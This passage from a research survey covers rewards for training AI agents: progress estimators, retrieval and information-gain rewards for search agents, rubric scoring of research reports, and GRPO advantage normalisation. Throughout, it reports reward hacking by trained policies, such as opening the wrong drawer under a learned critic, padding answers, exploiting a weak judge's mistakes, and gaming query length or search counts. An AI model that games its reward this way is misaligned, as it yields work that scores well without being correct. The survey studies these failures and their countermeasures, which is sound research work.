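A progress estimator can also fail when different stages of a task look alike. *Rethink Before You Execute* (2026) points out that position labels work only if every moment in the task looks different. In that paper, a monitor trained on a mirrored task, where the same images appear with conflicting labels, learned nothing useful. If two identical screens occur at 20% and 80% progress, an estimator that sees only the screen must give both the same number, so its average error across the two is at least 30 percentage points.

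Access to the history doesn't necessarily solve this. *ProgressCompass* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five estimators on 24 robot tasks with repeated or hidden steps, such as pressing a button eight times. Average errors were between 16 and 31 points on a 100-point scale, even for models that read the whole history. Telling each model which step was under way, and where that step began on the scale, cut the errors by 77–82%. When the models had to continue from their own previous estimate, the improvement ranged from 7% to 70%. Much of the difficulty was therefore in knowing when a step had ended. This problem is easier in the shop than on video because a language-model agent with a tool log can count completed calls exactly.

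Failures that resemble success do the most damage in reinforcement learning. *CriticHack* (2026) trained a simulated robot to open a particular drawer, using Robometer's score as the reward. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. When the simulator's own success signal was the reward, only the success rate rose. Robometer can cause this problem even if it ranks correct attempts above wrong-drawer ones. If a stalled attempt scores 0.2, the wrong drawer 0.7 and the right one 0.9, the policy raises its reward by turning stalled attempts into either of the other two. Developers can look for such cases before training by scoring the initial policy's failures. In the shop example, charging an exchange to the wrong card would be a similar failure.

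*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a policy using only rewards from a vision-language model. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task because the model often labeled it successful too early.

An estimator can also become outdated as the policy improves and reaches situations missing from the estimator's training data. ProgRM learned from rollouts by an untrained Qwen model and GPT-4o-mini, not from the policies it later rewarded. Müller and Kudenko keep labelling new images as their agent explores. *ProgAgent* (2026) instead keeps training its estimator on progress in expert recordings, while also training it to give low-confidence predictions near zero for the policy's own data. This prevents large rewards for unfamiliar states, but it may also give the agent too little credit for finding a good route that isn't in any expert recording.

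## What can a search agent be rewarded for before it answers?

Like the shop agent's look-ups, a search usually changes nothing that a state check could grade. But the developers of a training question know its correct answer, and often the documents or facts behind it, so a program can score the text each search returns. It can look for a known document or name, count the required facts that earlier searches had not found, or measure how much the text raises the model's probability of giving the right answer.

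These rewards mostly target multi-hop questions, where the agent needs one search result to know what to look up next. *IG-Search* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who is the father of the father of modern experimental psychology?" The agent has to identify the psychologist, Wilhelm Wundt, and then find his father, Maximilian Wundt.

### Known documents and names

The simplest check needs only the correct answer. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, gave failed rollouts a bonus if any retrieved passage contained the answer as a string. For a rollout in the required format,

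R = 1 if the final answer is right, otherwise λ + 0.1h,

where λ is a small reward for the format, and h is 1 if the correct answer appears in the retrieved text and 0 if it doesn't. This check often misses a good first search, because the document that identifies Wilhelm Wundt may not name his father. It can also give false credit, since a short answer such as "1889" may appear in an unrelated passage.

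A developer who builds the questions can check for more than the answer. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *InfoAgent*, generate questions from trees of linked Wikipedia entities and replace names and dates with vague descriptions. They know which entities the agent has to identify, so they can calculate recall, the share of those entities that turned up in its search results. The reward is

R = min(correct + λ · recall, 1),

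where "correct" is 1 or 0 and λ is now the weight of the bonus. A small ranking model decides whether an entity turned up, because exact matching of names or web addresses found fewer of them.

StepSearch, which Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *StepSearch*, developed for multi-hop questions, measures how closely the results match a set of gold documents, the ones known to contain the needed information. For gold document i, let cᵢ be its highest similarity to any document from the current search, and mᵢ its highest similarity to any document from earlier searches. With n gold documents,

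gain = (1/n) Σᵢ max(cᵢ − mᵢ, 0),

reward = gain − share of the returned documents that an earlier search already returned.

The similarity depends on shared words, with rare words counting more. Over a whole rollout, the gains add up to the average of the best similarities, so their total cannot exceed 1. The redundancy penalty can reach 1 on every search after the first, so its total has no such limit. StepSearch also rewards queries, at the end of the rollout, for resembling keywords written by GPT-4o.

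### Newly found facts

A gold document may contain several facts, or only part of one that the agent needs. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *EG-GRPO*, therefore reward the facts themselves. Their questions come with a list of K facts, left over from the process that generated them. After each rollout, a language model reads the search results and finds the first one that states each fact. The reward for a turn is

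r = (facts first found on that turn) / K,

so finding the same fact again earns nothing. A turn's return also includes discounted rewards from later turns, which gives an early search some credit for discoveries it leads to.

One of their questions asks which journal published a certain writer's research on African literature, an article with "polyphony" in its title. The question also describes a European tour that visited the continent the writer studied and ended in the year a film about a US president came out. Of the seven listed facts, four concern the tour and the film, and three concern the writer. An agent that searches for the article directly could answer correctly after finding only the three facts about the writer, which would give it 43% coverage.

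Such shortcuts may be common, since a typical successful agent found less than half of the listed facts. Across 320 training questions with eight attempts each, median coverage was 42% for correct rollouts and 26% for incorrect ones, so finding more facts was still associated with success.

### Probability of the right answer

IG-Search doesn't need gold documents or a list of facts. It measures how much the retrieved text raises the model's own probability of the correct answer, compared with random text:

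IG = log P(answer | real results) − average of log P(answer | random results).

Both terms include the current query and everything the agent read and wrote before this search. The three random results come from searches for other questions in the same training batch, so they are about as long as the real ones. The method divides each log probability by the number of tokens in the answer. When Liang and colleagues compared the real results with an empty context instead, the agent did no better than it did without an information-gain reward.

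The raw values need several corrections. If the model already knows that Paris is the capital of France, a relevant document barely changes its confidence in the answer. In one example, a good search for the year the Eiffel Tower was completed scored −0.24 because the document also mentioned 1887, which made the model less sure of the correct year, 1889. IG-Search therefore sets values between −0.5 and 0.5 to zero, and it also compresses values above 3 and multiplies negative ones by 0.1. It then multiplies the result by 0.3 and spreads it over the tokens of the search query, on top of their GRPO advantage.

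The measure works for short answers, whereas a long research report has no single phrase whose probability could stand for success.

### Three rewards for the same two searches

In the Wundt example, the agent first searches for "father of modern experimental psychology" and then for "Wilhelm Wundt father". The first search returns a page that identifies Wundt and also names his father. The information-gain values in the table come from Liang and colleagues, and the similarities behind the StepSearch row are invented.

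| Reward | First search | Second search | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepSearch | +0.60 | −0.08 | The gold documents |
| EG-GRPO | 1 | 0 | A list of facts and a judge |
| IG-Search | +1.52 | +0.74 | The answer |

In StepSearch, suppose the first search returns results with a similarity of 0.8 to the gold document on the founder of the field and 0.4 to the one on his family, for a gain of 0.6. The second search scores 0.3 and 0.9, so only the family document adds to the gain, which is 0.25. If one of the three documents returned by the second search had already come up, the penalty is 0.33 and the reward is negative, even though this search found the best source for the answer.

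EG-GRPO credits both facts to the first search because its results contained both. But the agent's summary of them mentioned only Wilhelm, so the agent noticed the father's name only after the second search.

Information gain is the only one of the three measures that gives both searches positive credit. After the first search, the model's average probability per answer token is about 13%, compared with 3% if random text replaces the search results. After the second, it is 66%, compared with 32%. The rise from 13% to 32% must come from what the agent wrote, such as its second query, because the second search contributed only random text in that comparison. IGPO, an earlier method, rewards the change from one turn to the next, which would be 1.66 here. Comparing the real results with random text gives 0.74, the part due to the documents.

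### Studies that found gains

IG-Search has the most direct evidence that its reward helps. Liang and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and tested it on seven benchmarks. Its answers exactly matched the reference 43.0% of the time, compared with 40.5% for AutoRefine, the method that IG-Search builds on. Each figure is an average over three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.8 points respectively. At four model sizes from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the gain was between 2.1 and 3.5 points. On questions that needed only one search, the agent trained with IG-Search averaged 1.3 searches, compared with 2.0 for AutoRefine.

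Luo and colleagues tested EG-GRPO on five benchmarks of difficult web searches. Its average accuracy was 5.0 points higher than GRPO's with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 3.6 points higher with a 30-billion-parameter one. Nearly half of the smaller model's gain came from one benchmark, GAIA, where its score rose from 34.8% to 45.9%. On BrowseComp, the hardest of the five for these models, it rose only from 6.7% to 8.0%. Doubling the evidence reward's weight lowered the GAIA score to 37.2%, which the team attributes to emphasizing gathering evidence too much over putting the answer together.

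The StepSearch gains look larger but are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues used PPO, an older algorithm that trains a separate value model, and placed the reward for each search on that search's last token. A three-billion-parameter model averaged 29% exact match over four multi-hop benchmarks, compared with 18% when only the final answer earned a reward. For a seven-billion-parameter model, the averages were 36% and 32%.

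Much of the smaller model's gain may come from learning to use the search tool at all. Jin and colleagues started from the same three-billion-parameter model and also trained it with PPO. On the same four benchmarks, it scored 17% when rewarded only for the final answer and 31% when also rewarded for the correct format. The 31% score matches StepSearch's without any reward for what the searches found. However, Jin and colleagues used different training questions, and about nine times as many, so the StepSearch model may have learned more from each question.

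Removing parts of StepSearch gave inconsistent results. The smaller model scored 30% when trained with only the answer reward and the gain, about the same as with the full method. Removing only the redundancy penalty lowered the larger model's average from 36% to 31%, slightly below its average when trained on the final answer alone.

### Studies that found no benefit

Jin and colleagues compared training with and without their retrieval bonus, using the format reward in both cases. The table shows average exact match on seven benchmarks.

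| Model and algorithm | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, PPO | 38.9% | 34.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 38.2% | 38.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 43.4% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 42.0% | 41.0% |

Larger bonuses lowered scores further. Jin and colleagues argue that the final answer already rewards good queries, because an agent that retrieves the right information is more likely to answer correctly. Their experiments with different search engines support this. Without a retrieval bonus, the agent soon learned to stop searching when the engine returned random passages. It learned to search more often with a weak keyword-based engine, and to make a moderate number of searches with a better one.

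However, a reward for the final answer can reinforce good queries only if some rollouts search and then succeed. In another of their experiments, a seven-billion-parameter model specialised for reasoning rarely called the search engine early in training, so few of its rollouts both searched and succeeded. Its training with GRPO collapsed, and it scored only 10%.

InfoAgent's recall bonus also had little effect on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. With a weight of 0.9, the training reward was about 0.2 higher than without the bonus, but accuracy during training hardly changed. Since correct rollouts already earn the maximum of 1, the extra reward came from failed ones. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 28.5% without the bonus, 27.2% with a weight of 0.5, and 26.7% with 0.9.

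Such a bonus can weaken the incentive to answer correctly. Suppose four of eight rollouts succeed, two find every entity but answer wrongly, and two find nothing. Without the bonus, GRPO gives each success an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. With a bonus weight of 0.9, the successes get +0.65, the two that found every entity but answered wrongly get +0.42, and the two that found nothing get −1.72, so training reinforces these wrong answers nearly two-thirds as strongly as the right ones.

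### Possible reasons for the disagreement

| Study | Model size, in billions | Search tool in training | Training questions | What shares the credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 3 and 7 | Wikipedia copy | Natural Questions, HotpotQA | Whole failed rollout |
| InfoAgent | 14 | Live web | 5,700 synthetic, multi-step | Whole failed rollout |
| StepSearch | 3 and 7 | Local document collection | 19,000 multi-hop | Each search |
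| EG-GRPO | 4 and 30 | Live web | 2,316 synthetic, multi-step | Each turn |
| IG-Search | 1.5 to 14 | Wikipedia copy | Natural Questions, HotpotQA | Query tokens |

Neither model size nor the search tool separates the positive results from the negative ones. Live web search and fixed collections appear in both groups. Jin and colleagues used the same sources of questions as IG-Search and models from the same family, so the difference between their results must come from something else, such as how they measured a search or where they assigned credit.

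A plausible reason for both negative results is that the bonuses, which only failed rollouts could earn, were shared by all the turns in a rollout. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this makes it hard for the agent to learn which search found an entity. A test by Liang and colleagues supports this explanation. Their average score was 40.3% without an information-gain reward, 41.3% when the reward affected every token, 42.2% when it affected only the query tokens and the reasoning before each query, and 43.0% when it affected only the query tokens.

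But credit for a whole rollout can still help. Luo and colleagues compared EG-GRPO with a method that adds a score for cited evidence to the reward for the whole rollout. That method improved on GRPO by 1.3 points with the smaller model and 1.8 with the larger. They also describe earlier gains from E-GRPO, which rewards whole rollouts for matching entities, much as InfoAgent does. The gains in both comparisons could have come from a better measure or different training questions.

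How much a reward for searching adds also depends on how hard the questions are for the model being trained. InfoAgent's questions are hard by most standards, since OpenAI's o3 needed about 20 tool calls on average to solve one. But for reinforcement learning, the team kept only those that its fine-tuned model solved in 25% to 75% of test attempts. At a 25% success rate, 90% of groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures, so the outcome reward usually provides a training signal. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their training questions were easy enough for the outcome reward to teach most of the skills needed. In IG-Search, by contrast, all rollouts failed for about 58% of the questions at the start of training, which left more for a search reward to add. That share fell to 10% by the end.

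The quality of the search tool can matter more than any of these rewards. In a shorter InfoAgent experiment without the recall bonus, agents trained with the team's own search tool scored 10.0% on BrowseComp, while agents trained with a simple Wikipedia search scored 6.7%. Both groups used the team's tool during the test.

### Preventing false credit

An agent that remembers an answer could write it down and earn credit for finding it. The reward should therefore count only text that the search tool returned. EG-GRPO does this by showing its judge the search results and telling it not to count the agent's own inferences. In a check of 67 facts from ten rollouts, the judge agreed with people 91% of the time on whether the search results supported a fact.

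AutoRefine's retrieval reward, which IG-Search keeps, is less strict. It checks whether the agent's summaries of the search results contain the correct answer, so an agent could earn it by writing the answer from memory. Checking the search tool's own text can also produce false matches. In InfoAgent's tool, a language model is given the query and writes a short snippet about each page, so a mistaken snippet could contain the answer even if the page doesn't.

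An agent can also exploit how a method distributes its reward. When IG-Search gave the full bonus to every query token instead of dividing it among them, the agent learned to write unnecessarily long queries. When negative values counted in full, it learned to avoid searching. Searches fell towards one per question, compared with about 1.85 normally, and average accuracy dropped to 39.1%, lower than with no information-gain reward.

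### Finding evidence and using it

An agent can retrieve the answer and still get the question wrong. In one failed IG-Search rollout, the agent had to name the director of the film that won Best Picture for 1994. Its first search returned a page listing Robert Zemeckis as the director of *Forrest Gump*, but the agent recorded only the film's title in its summary. It then searched for the director, found a page with the producer's name, and gave that name as its answer.

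Jin and colleagues' check would give this agent full credit for its evidence, and so would EG-GRPO's if its list held these two facts. Information gain also rates the first search highly, at 1.58. IG-Search limits the harm by rewarding only the query, which was good, and not the careless summary or the wrong answer. But the step reward doesn't teach the agent to read the page more carefully. Only the reward for the whole rollout can do that, and it gave no signal here because every rollout in the group failed.

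Retrieving more text can make answers worse. In *SEEDS*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, either the top three or the top ten results of each search. Average exact match on six benchmarks was 37.5% with three results and 35.3% with ten. A reward for retrieval hits would still favour the longer list, because the top ten always include the top three.

The SEEDS method separates finding a document from reading it. The agent sees a short preview of ten results and chooses which to open in full. Without any training, this raised exact match to 41.6%, and the agent read 3.1 full documents per question, compared with 7.7 when it always got the top three. A system that took the same number of documents from the top of the list would have missed about 44% of those the agent opened.

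A developer could also reward the agent for choosing to open a useful document, giving no credit for documents that only appear in the search results. Liu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model with rewards for both the final answer and the selection of evidence. Average exact match rose from 37.1% to 39.3%, but results varied between benchmarks. The training also began with supervised examples, so the contribution of the selection reward is unknown.

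## How are research reports scored against a rubric during training?

A program can check a short answer against the correct one, but a research report has no single right answer. Two good reports on how well heat pumps work in cold climates, for example, could draw on different studies and word their conclusions differently. Developers therefore write a rubric for each question, much like the checklists for tool-use dialogues, and a language model judges the finished report against it.

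Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, compute the score as

S = Σ (weight × judgment) / (sum of the positive weights),

where each judgment is 0, 0.5 or 1. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, so a report that has the fault loses points.

| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how efficiency changes as the temperature falls | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
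| Compares running costs with a gas boiler | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Explains when a house needs backup heating | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Copies long passages from its sources | −0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Score | | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Report B covers everything, but it copies its sources, so it ranks second. If copying had a weight of −0.1, report B would score 0.9 and rank first.

Under this formula, a report that only copies gets −0.4. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) keeps scores between 0 and 1. It gives credit for each fault a report avoids and divides by the sum of the weights' absolute values. Reports A and B then score 0.89 and 0.71, and an empty report scores 0.29. If the rubric is the only reward, both formulas give the same advantages in GRPO.

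### Criteria that change during training

DR Tulu is an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that searches the web and scientific papers and writes reports with citations. Before training, a program runs a search on each question, and a language model turns the results into initial scoring criteria that stay in use throughout training. The search makes the criteria more specific. Of the criteria based on a search, 56% named a fact the report should state, compared with 22% of those a model wrote from memory. Most of the others only required the report to discuss some topic, so a report could meet them while getting the facts wrong.

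Training then adds more criteria. At each step, the policy writes eight reports per question. GPT-4.1 reads the reports, their search results and the existing criteria, then proposes up to five new criteria that separate the better reports from the worse ones. A positive criterion may reward a useful finding that only one of the eight reports contains. Copying sources word for word raises the citation score, so a negative criterion may penalize it.

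GPT-4.1-mini judges the reports. The program drops any added criterion on which all eight reports scored the same. Of the rest, it keeps the five whose scores have the largest standard deviations. A criterion that four of the eight reports meet has a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 0.33 for one that a single report meets. This rule limits the cost of judging and helps keep the reports in a group from all getting similar scores. But it drops a criterion that every report fails, however important, and it can favour a criterion that the judge scores almost at random.

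Shao and colleagues illustrated the benefit of an evolving rubric by training on a single request for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before answering. Initially, the rubric only required the survey to mention the first paper on the method. Some rollouts unexpectedly consisted of Python code. The rubric soon gained a penalty for irrelevant code, which then became rarer.

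### Rewards for format, searches and citations

Three smaller rewards supplement the rubric. One is a format reward, which gives 0.5 for marking the final answer in the correct format, 0.3 for including a citation and 0.2 for making a search. Another is a search reward, which is the number of searches divided by three, up to a maximum of 1.

For the citation reward, a program splits the report into claims. A judge rates how well the cited text supports each claim (r = 1, 0.5 or 0) and whether that text is relevant (p = 1 or 0). A claim without a citation gets p = 1, with r = 0 if it needs a source and r = 1 if it doesn't. Each claim scores 2rp/(r + p), or 0 if both are 0, and

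citation reward = 0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × share of cited sources that the agent actually retrieved.

Suppose a report makes ten claims, with six fully supported, three partially supported and one lacking a source it needs. The average claim score is (6 + 3 × 0.67 + 0)/10 = 0.8. If all the cited sources are real, the reward is 0.88.

These checks slowed training, so the team switched the citation reward off after 650 steps. In a comparison run to step 1,300, the benchmark average was 61.2 without the citation reward and 60.6 with it, so most of the progress in that phase came from the rubric. But citation quality later declined, and the team switched the reward back on for steps 3,350 to 4,000.

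### How much the evolving criteria helped

DR Tulu first learned to imitate 16,000 rollouts, mostly from GPT-5. It then trained with reinforcement learning on about 9,000 questions for 4,000 steps, which took 27,000 GPU-hours. The team tested it on four benchmarks, which cover scientific literature (ScholarQA-CS2), health (HealthBench), scholarly questions (ResearchQA) and general research (DeepResearchBench). All four use rubrics that people wrote or checked.

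| Agent | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with the same search tools | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 | 31.9 |
| DR Tulu after imitation | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 53.9 |
| DR Tulu after reinforcement learning | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch (30B) | 46.5 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 | 50.0 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 | 64.9 |

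Tongyi DeepResearch was the best open model before DR Tulu, but it loses many points on ScholarQA-CS2 because it doesn't write citations. DR Tulu leads it by 5 to 9 points on the other three benchmarks. OpenAI's product did better than DR Tulu on three of the four benchmarks, so DR Tulu's higher average depends on its ScholarQA-CS2 score.

Without the evolving criteria, performance was up to two points lower, and the gap widened over 2,500 steps. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on updating the rubric. The source of the fixed criteria also mattered. In a separate test, 500 steps of training raised the average score from 54.7 to 56.7 with search-based criteria and to 55.6 with criteria written from memory. With one general rubric for all questions, it reached only 54.8.

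### Building the question and the criteria together

DR Tulu starts with a question and has to infer what a good answer should contain. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reverses this order. It picks a topic from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers and splits it into narrower questions, up to three levels deep, with supporting documents for each. The result is an evidence tree with about 39 leaves, or endpoints.

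A language model selects about five leaves from the tree, merges them step by step into one research question, and writes about seven criteria. For heat pumps, the leaves might cover efficiency, running costs and backup heating, and the question would ask about all three. Factual criteria make up 58% of the total and come with supporting passages. The others check reasoning, such as whether the report draws a comparison. GPT-5.1 then reviews each question with its criteria. It revised 91.5% of the examples, most often because the question and criteria didn't match, even though the tree was meant to prevent such mismatches.

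The judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4, and the program rescales the weighted average to between 0 and 1. The full reward is

R = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × searches.

A report with a rubric score of 0.85, perfect format, a citation score of 0.88 and three searches receives a reward of 0.425 + 0.2 + 0.176 + 0.05 ≈ 0.85. The search component reaches its maximum at six tool calls, so three more calls would add 0.05, as much as raising the rubric score by 0.1. Once every report in a group has the right format, the format component adds 0.2 to each reward and cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward.

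Zhu and colleagues measured what the tree adds by training on the same questions with criteria from different sources. The table shows averages over three benchmarks after 75 steps.

| Source of the criteria | Average |
|---|---|
| Evidence tree, reviewed by GPT-5.1 | 67.1 |
| Evidence tree, reviewed by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.0 |
| Evidence tree, not reviewed | 65.6 |
| The question alone | 64.8 |
| The question and a search | 63.3 |

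Without the review, the tree was only 0.8 points ahead of criteria written from the question alone. The comparison also favours the tree, because the questions came from it. Search-based criteria did worst here, although they did best in the DR Tulu experiment, possibly because a single search on a broad question finds only some of the evidence the question was built to cover.

A more direct test supports the tree-based criteria. The team replaced three to five facts in each of 750 reports with plausible errors. Tree-based criteria failed to score the original higher in 6.1% of pairs, compared with 13.2% for search-based criteria.

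DeepRubric's model, also based on Qwen3-8B, averaged 68.3 after 140 steps and 750 GPU-hours. DR Tulu averaged 68.2 after 1,900 steps and about 9,700 GPU-hours, roughly 13 times as many. DeepRubric used fewer GPU-hours partly because it searched local documents instead of the live web. DR Tulu used about seven times as many rollouts. It kept improving with further training, and its final scores on the three benchmarks average 69.8, though the test questions differed somewhat. DeepRubric reached 69.4 when trained on twice as many questions for 280 steps.

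An outside comparison also found the two agents about equal. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (*Dr.Credit*, 2026) ran both with the same tools on four benchmarks, where DeepRubric averaged 55.2 and DR Tulu 55.5. The DeepRubric team ran a blind test of 30 pairs of reports, in which human evaluators preferred DeepRubric's report in 12 pairs and DR Tulu's in eight, with ten ties.

### What a high score can hide

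The heat pump rubric has no criterion for installation costs, so a false claim about them doesn't lower the score, and neither do ten pages of padding. Mahmoud and colleagues observed the effect of such gaps when they trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions without searching. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. All the weights in these rubrics were positive, so extra material could raise an answer's score but never lower it. They also found that meeting more "mentions X" criteria was associated with longer answers that made more claims.

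A policy can also learn habits that satisfy the same criterion on every question. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the example of opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, which counts as "well-organized" whatever the content. To counter this, it leaves out a random share of the criteria at each training step. *RARE* (2026) replaces criteria that no longer distinguish between answers. But *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that criteria that are revised during training respond only to behaviour the policy has already shown, so it looks for ways to exploit the rubric before training starts.

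The citation reward also has gaps. A claim with partial support and a relevant source still earns 0.67, and DeepRubric's instructions let the judge rate a claim "partially supported" even when a small part of it contradicts the source. Neither team's citation reward checks whether the source is reliable or whether the report sounds more certain than the evidence allows. On ScholarQA-CS2, DR Tulu scored 90.5 for the relevance of its citations but only 71.6 for how well they supported its claims.

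The choice of judge can matter as much as the criteria. When Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the policy increasingly learned to exploit its mistakes. The share of criteria newly marked as met in medical answers that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion.

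A weak judge did less harm in Shao and colleagues' experiments. After 1,000 steps, DR Tulu gained 4.4 points with Qwen3-8B as both judge and rubric writer, and 5.7 with the GPT models. This may be because criteria that name specific facts are easier to judge. The training reward was still a poor guide for choosing between models. A run that skipped the imitation stage got a higher training reward than one that included it, but did much worse on the benchmarks.

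### Agreement with experts

Language models can agree with experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with each other. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) compared three models with three financial analysts on 4,052 judgments. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.69 between models and analysts and 0.62 between analysts. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports that five annotators unanimously accepted 88.6% of a model judge's 254 verdicts, but this is weaker evidence because they saw the verdicts before making up their own minds.

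Partial scores are less reliable than all-or-nothing ones. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared three judges with human-reviewed labels on 3,695 criteria. The judges' F1 scores were between 0.84 and 0.89 when the only question was whether a report fully met a criterion, and between 0.63 and 0.81 when "partially satisfied" was a separate option. DR Tulu and DeepRubric both train on partial scores.

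Experts often disagree about whole reports. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), two experts preferred the same report in a pair 58% of the time, and a judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, though there were only ten pairs. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025), a model and experts ranked three reports in the same order 61% of the time, compared with 17% by chance.

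Accurate verdicts on individual criteria don't necessarily add up to an expert's overall opinion. *DEER* (2025) found that judges agreed with experts less when they scored many narrow items, and most when they also received expert guidance on the topic. Huang and colleagues found that the share of criteria met had a rank correlation of 0.60 with experts' overall ratings, which rose to 0.83 when the score also reflected how many subtopics a report covered and how far it pursued each one.

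Another option is to learn the criteria from people's choices between reports. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), a rubric writer trained this way gave better training rewards than GPT-5 or a general rubric written by people.

### No credit for individual searches

The judge grades only the finished report, so the score can't be used to tell which search found the useful evidence. GRPO gives every step in a run the same advantage, so a good report also reinforces the pointless searches made along the way. The rewards for individual searches described earlier mostly rely on a known answer or a list of facts. Dr.Credit, by Zhu and colleagues, uses the rubric instead and credits each tool call for the new support its results provide for each criterion.

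## How are step rewards combined with the final result in group-based training?

Scores for single steps, such as those Dr.Credit gives to tool calls, affect the policy only after the training method converts them into advantages. In GRPO, this conversion includes dividing by the group's standard deviation, which removes information about how large a reward was.

### Small rewards at full strength

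Suppose one of eight shop agents earns 0.1 for finding the customer and the other seven earn nothing. The mean is 0.0125 and the standard deviation is 0.033, so the first agent's advantage is √7, or about 2.65. If it had completed the exchange and earned 1, its advantage would still have been √7, because its distance from the mean and the standard deviation would both have been ten times larger. The training code behind *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) divides by n − 1 instead of n when it computes the variance, which gives 2.47 in both cases.

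A designer who sets a reward at 0.1 presumably wants it to count for little, but it does so only when another agent in the group earns a larger reward. If another agent completes the exchange and earns 1, the agent with 0.1 gets an advantage of −0.11 and the six with nothing get −0.42. On hard tasks, most groups contain no success, and finding the customer then gets the weight that a completed exchange would have had.

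*Learning When to Think* (2026) describes the same effect in groups where every answer is correct. A small penalty for longer reasoning creates tiny differences between the rewards, and the division turns them into full-sized advantages, so training focuses on length instead of harder problems. The paper's remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing. In the shop example, the agent with a reward of 0.1 would then get an advantage of 0.09, while a lone success would get 0.88.

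The division can also distort a graded reward that depends on exact values. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained a model to forecast events and rewarded it based on the probability it stated. With the division, the model's probabilities became too extreme and scored worse on two standard measures, although the model picked the right outcome about as often as it did without the division.

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes another correction, NGRPO, which adds an imaginary rollout with the maximum reward to the group. If this ninth rollout scores 1, the shop agent that scored 0.1 gets an advantage of −0.07 and the seven others get −0.39. Training then discourages all eight failed attempts, but it discourages the one that got furthest much less than the others.

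### Differences between failures

Partial credit also changes groups that contain a success. Suppose one agent completes the exchange, three earn 0.5 and four earn nothing. With only an outcome reward, the success gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. With partial credit, the success gets +1.98, the three half-finished attempts get +0.54 and the other four get −0.90. The gap between the success and the average failure shrinks from 3.02 to 2.26.

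In general, if a share p of the group succeeds,

gap = D / √(p(1 − p)D² + W),

where D is the average reward of the successes minus that of the failures, and W is the variance within each of these two sets, weighted by their sizes. If W is zero, D cancels, so giving every failure 0.5 changes nothing. Differences between failures raise W and narrow the gap. GRPO's advantages always have a variance of 1 within a group, so a reward that ranks the failures leaves less of that variance for separating right from wrong.

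### Five methods on one group

The next example has four agents and three turns. Agent A completes the exchange, B charges the wrong card, C fails to find the replacement and D fetches the wrong order. Each correct look-up earns 0.2.

| Agent | Turn 1: fetch the order | Turn 2: find the replacement | Turn 3: write the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
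| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let rᵢₜ be agent i's step reward on turn t, oᵢ its outcome reward and T the last turn. N(x) is GRPO's normalisation of x across the group.

The simplest method adds everything up and then normalises:

Aᵢ = N(Σₜ rᵢₜ + oᵢ).

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalise each kind of reward before adding them:

Aᵢ = N(Σₜ rᵢₜ) + N(oᵢ).

Their method, GDPO, then rescales the results across the whole training batch, so that extra rewards don't make the updates larger.

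MT-GRPO, which Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, introduced, normalises the step rewards separately for each turn. A turn's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards from that turn onwards:

Aᵢₜ = N(rᵢₜ) + αN(rᵢ,ₜ₊₁) + … + αᵀ⁻ᵗN(oᵢ),

where α is a discount between 0 and 1.

Ding, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, reverse the order. They first compute each turn's discounted return, counting the outcome as part of the last turn's reward. They then pool the returns from all turns of all rollouts and normalise them with a single mean and standard deviation.

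Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TRIP-Bench*, reward only improvement. If sᵢₜ is the score of the agent's work after turn t,

Aᵢₜ = N(sᵢₜ − sᵢ,ₜ₋₁),

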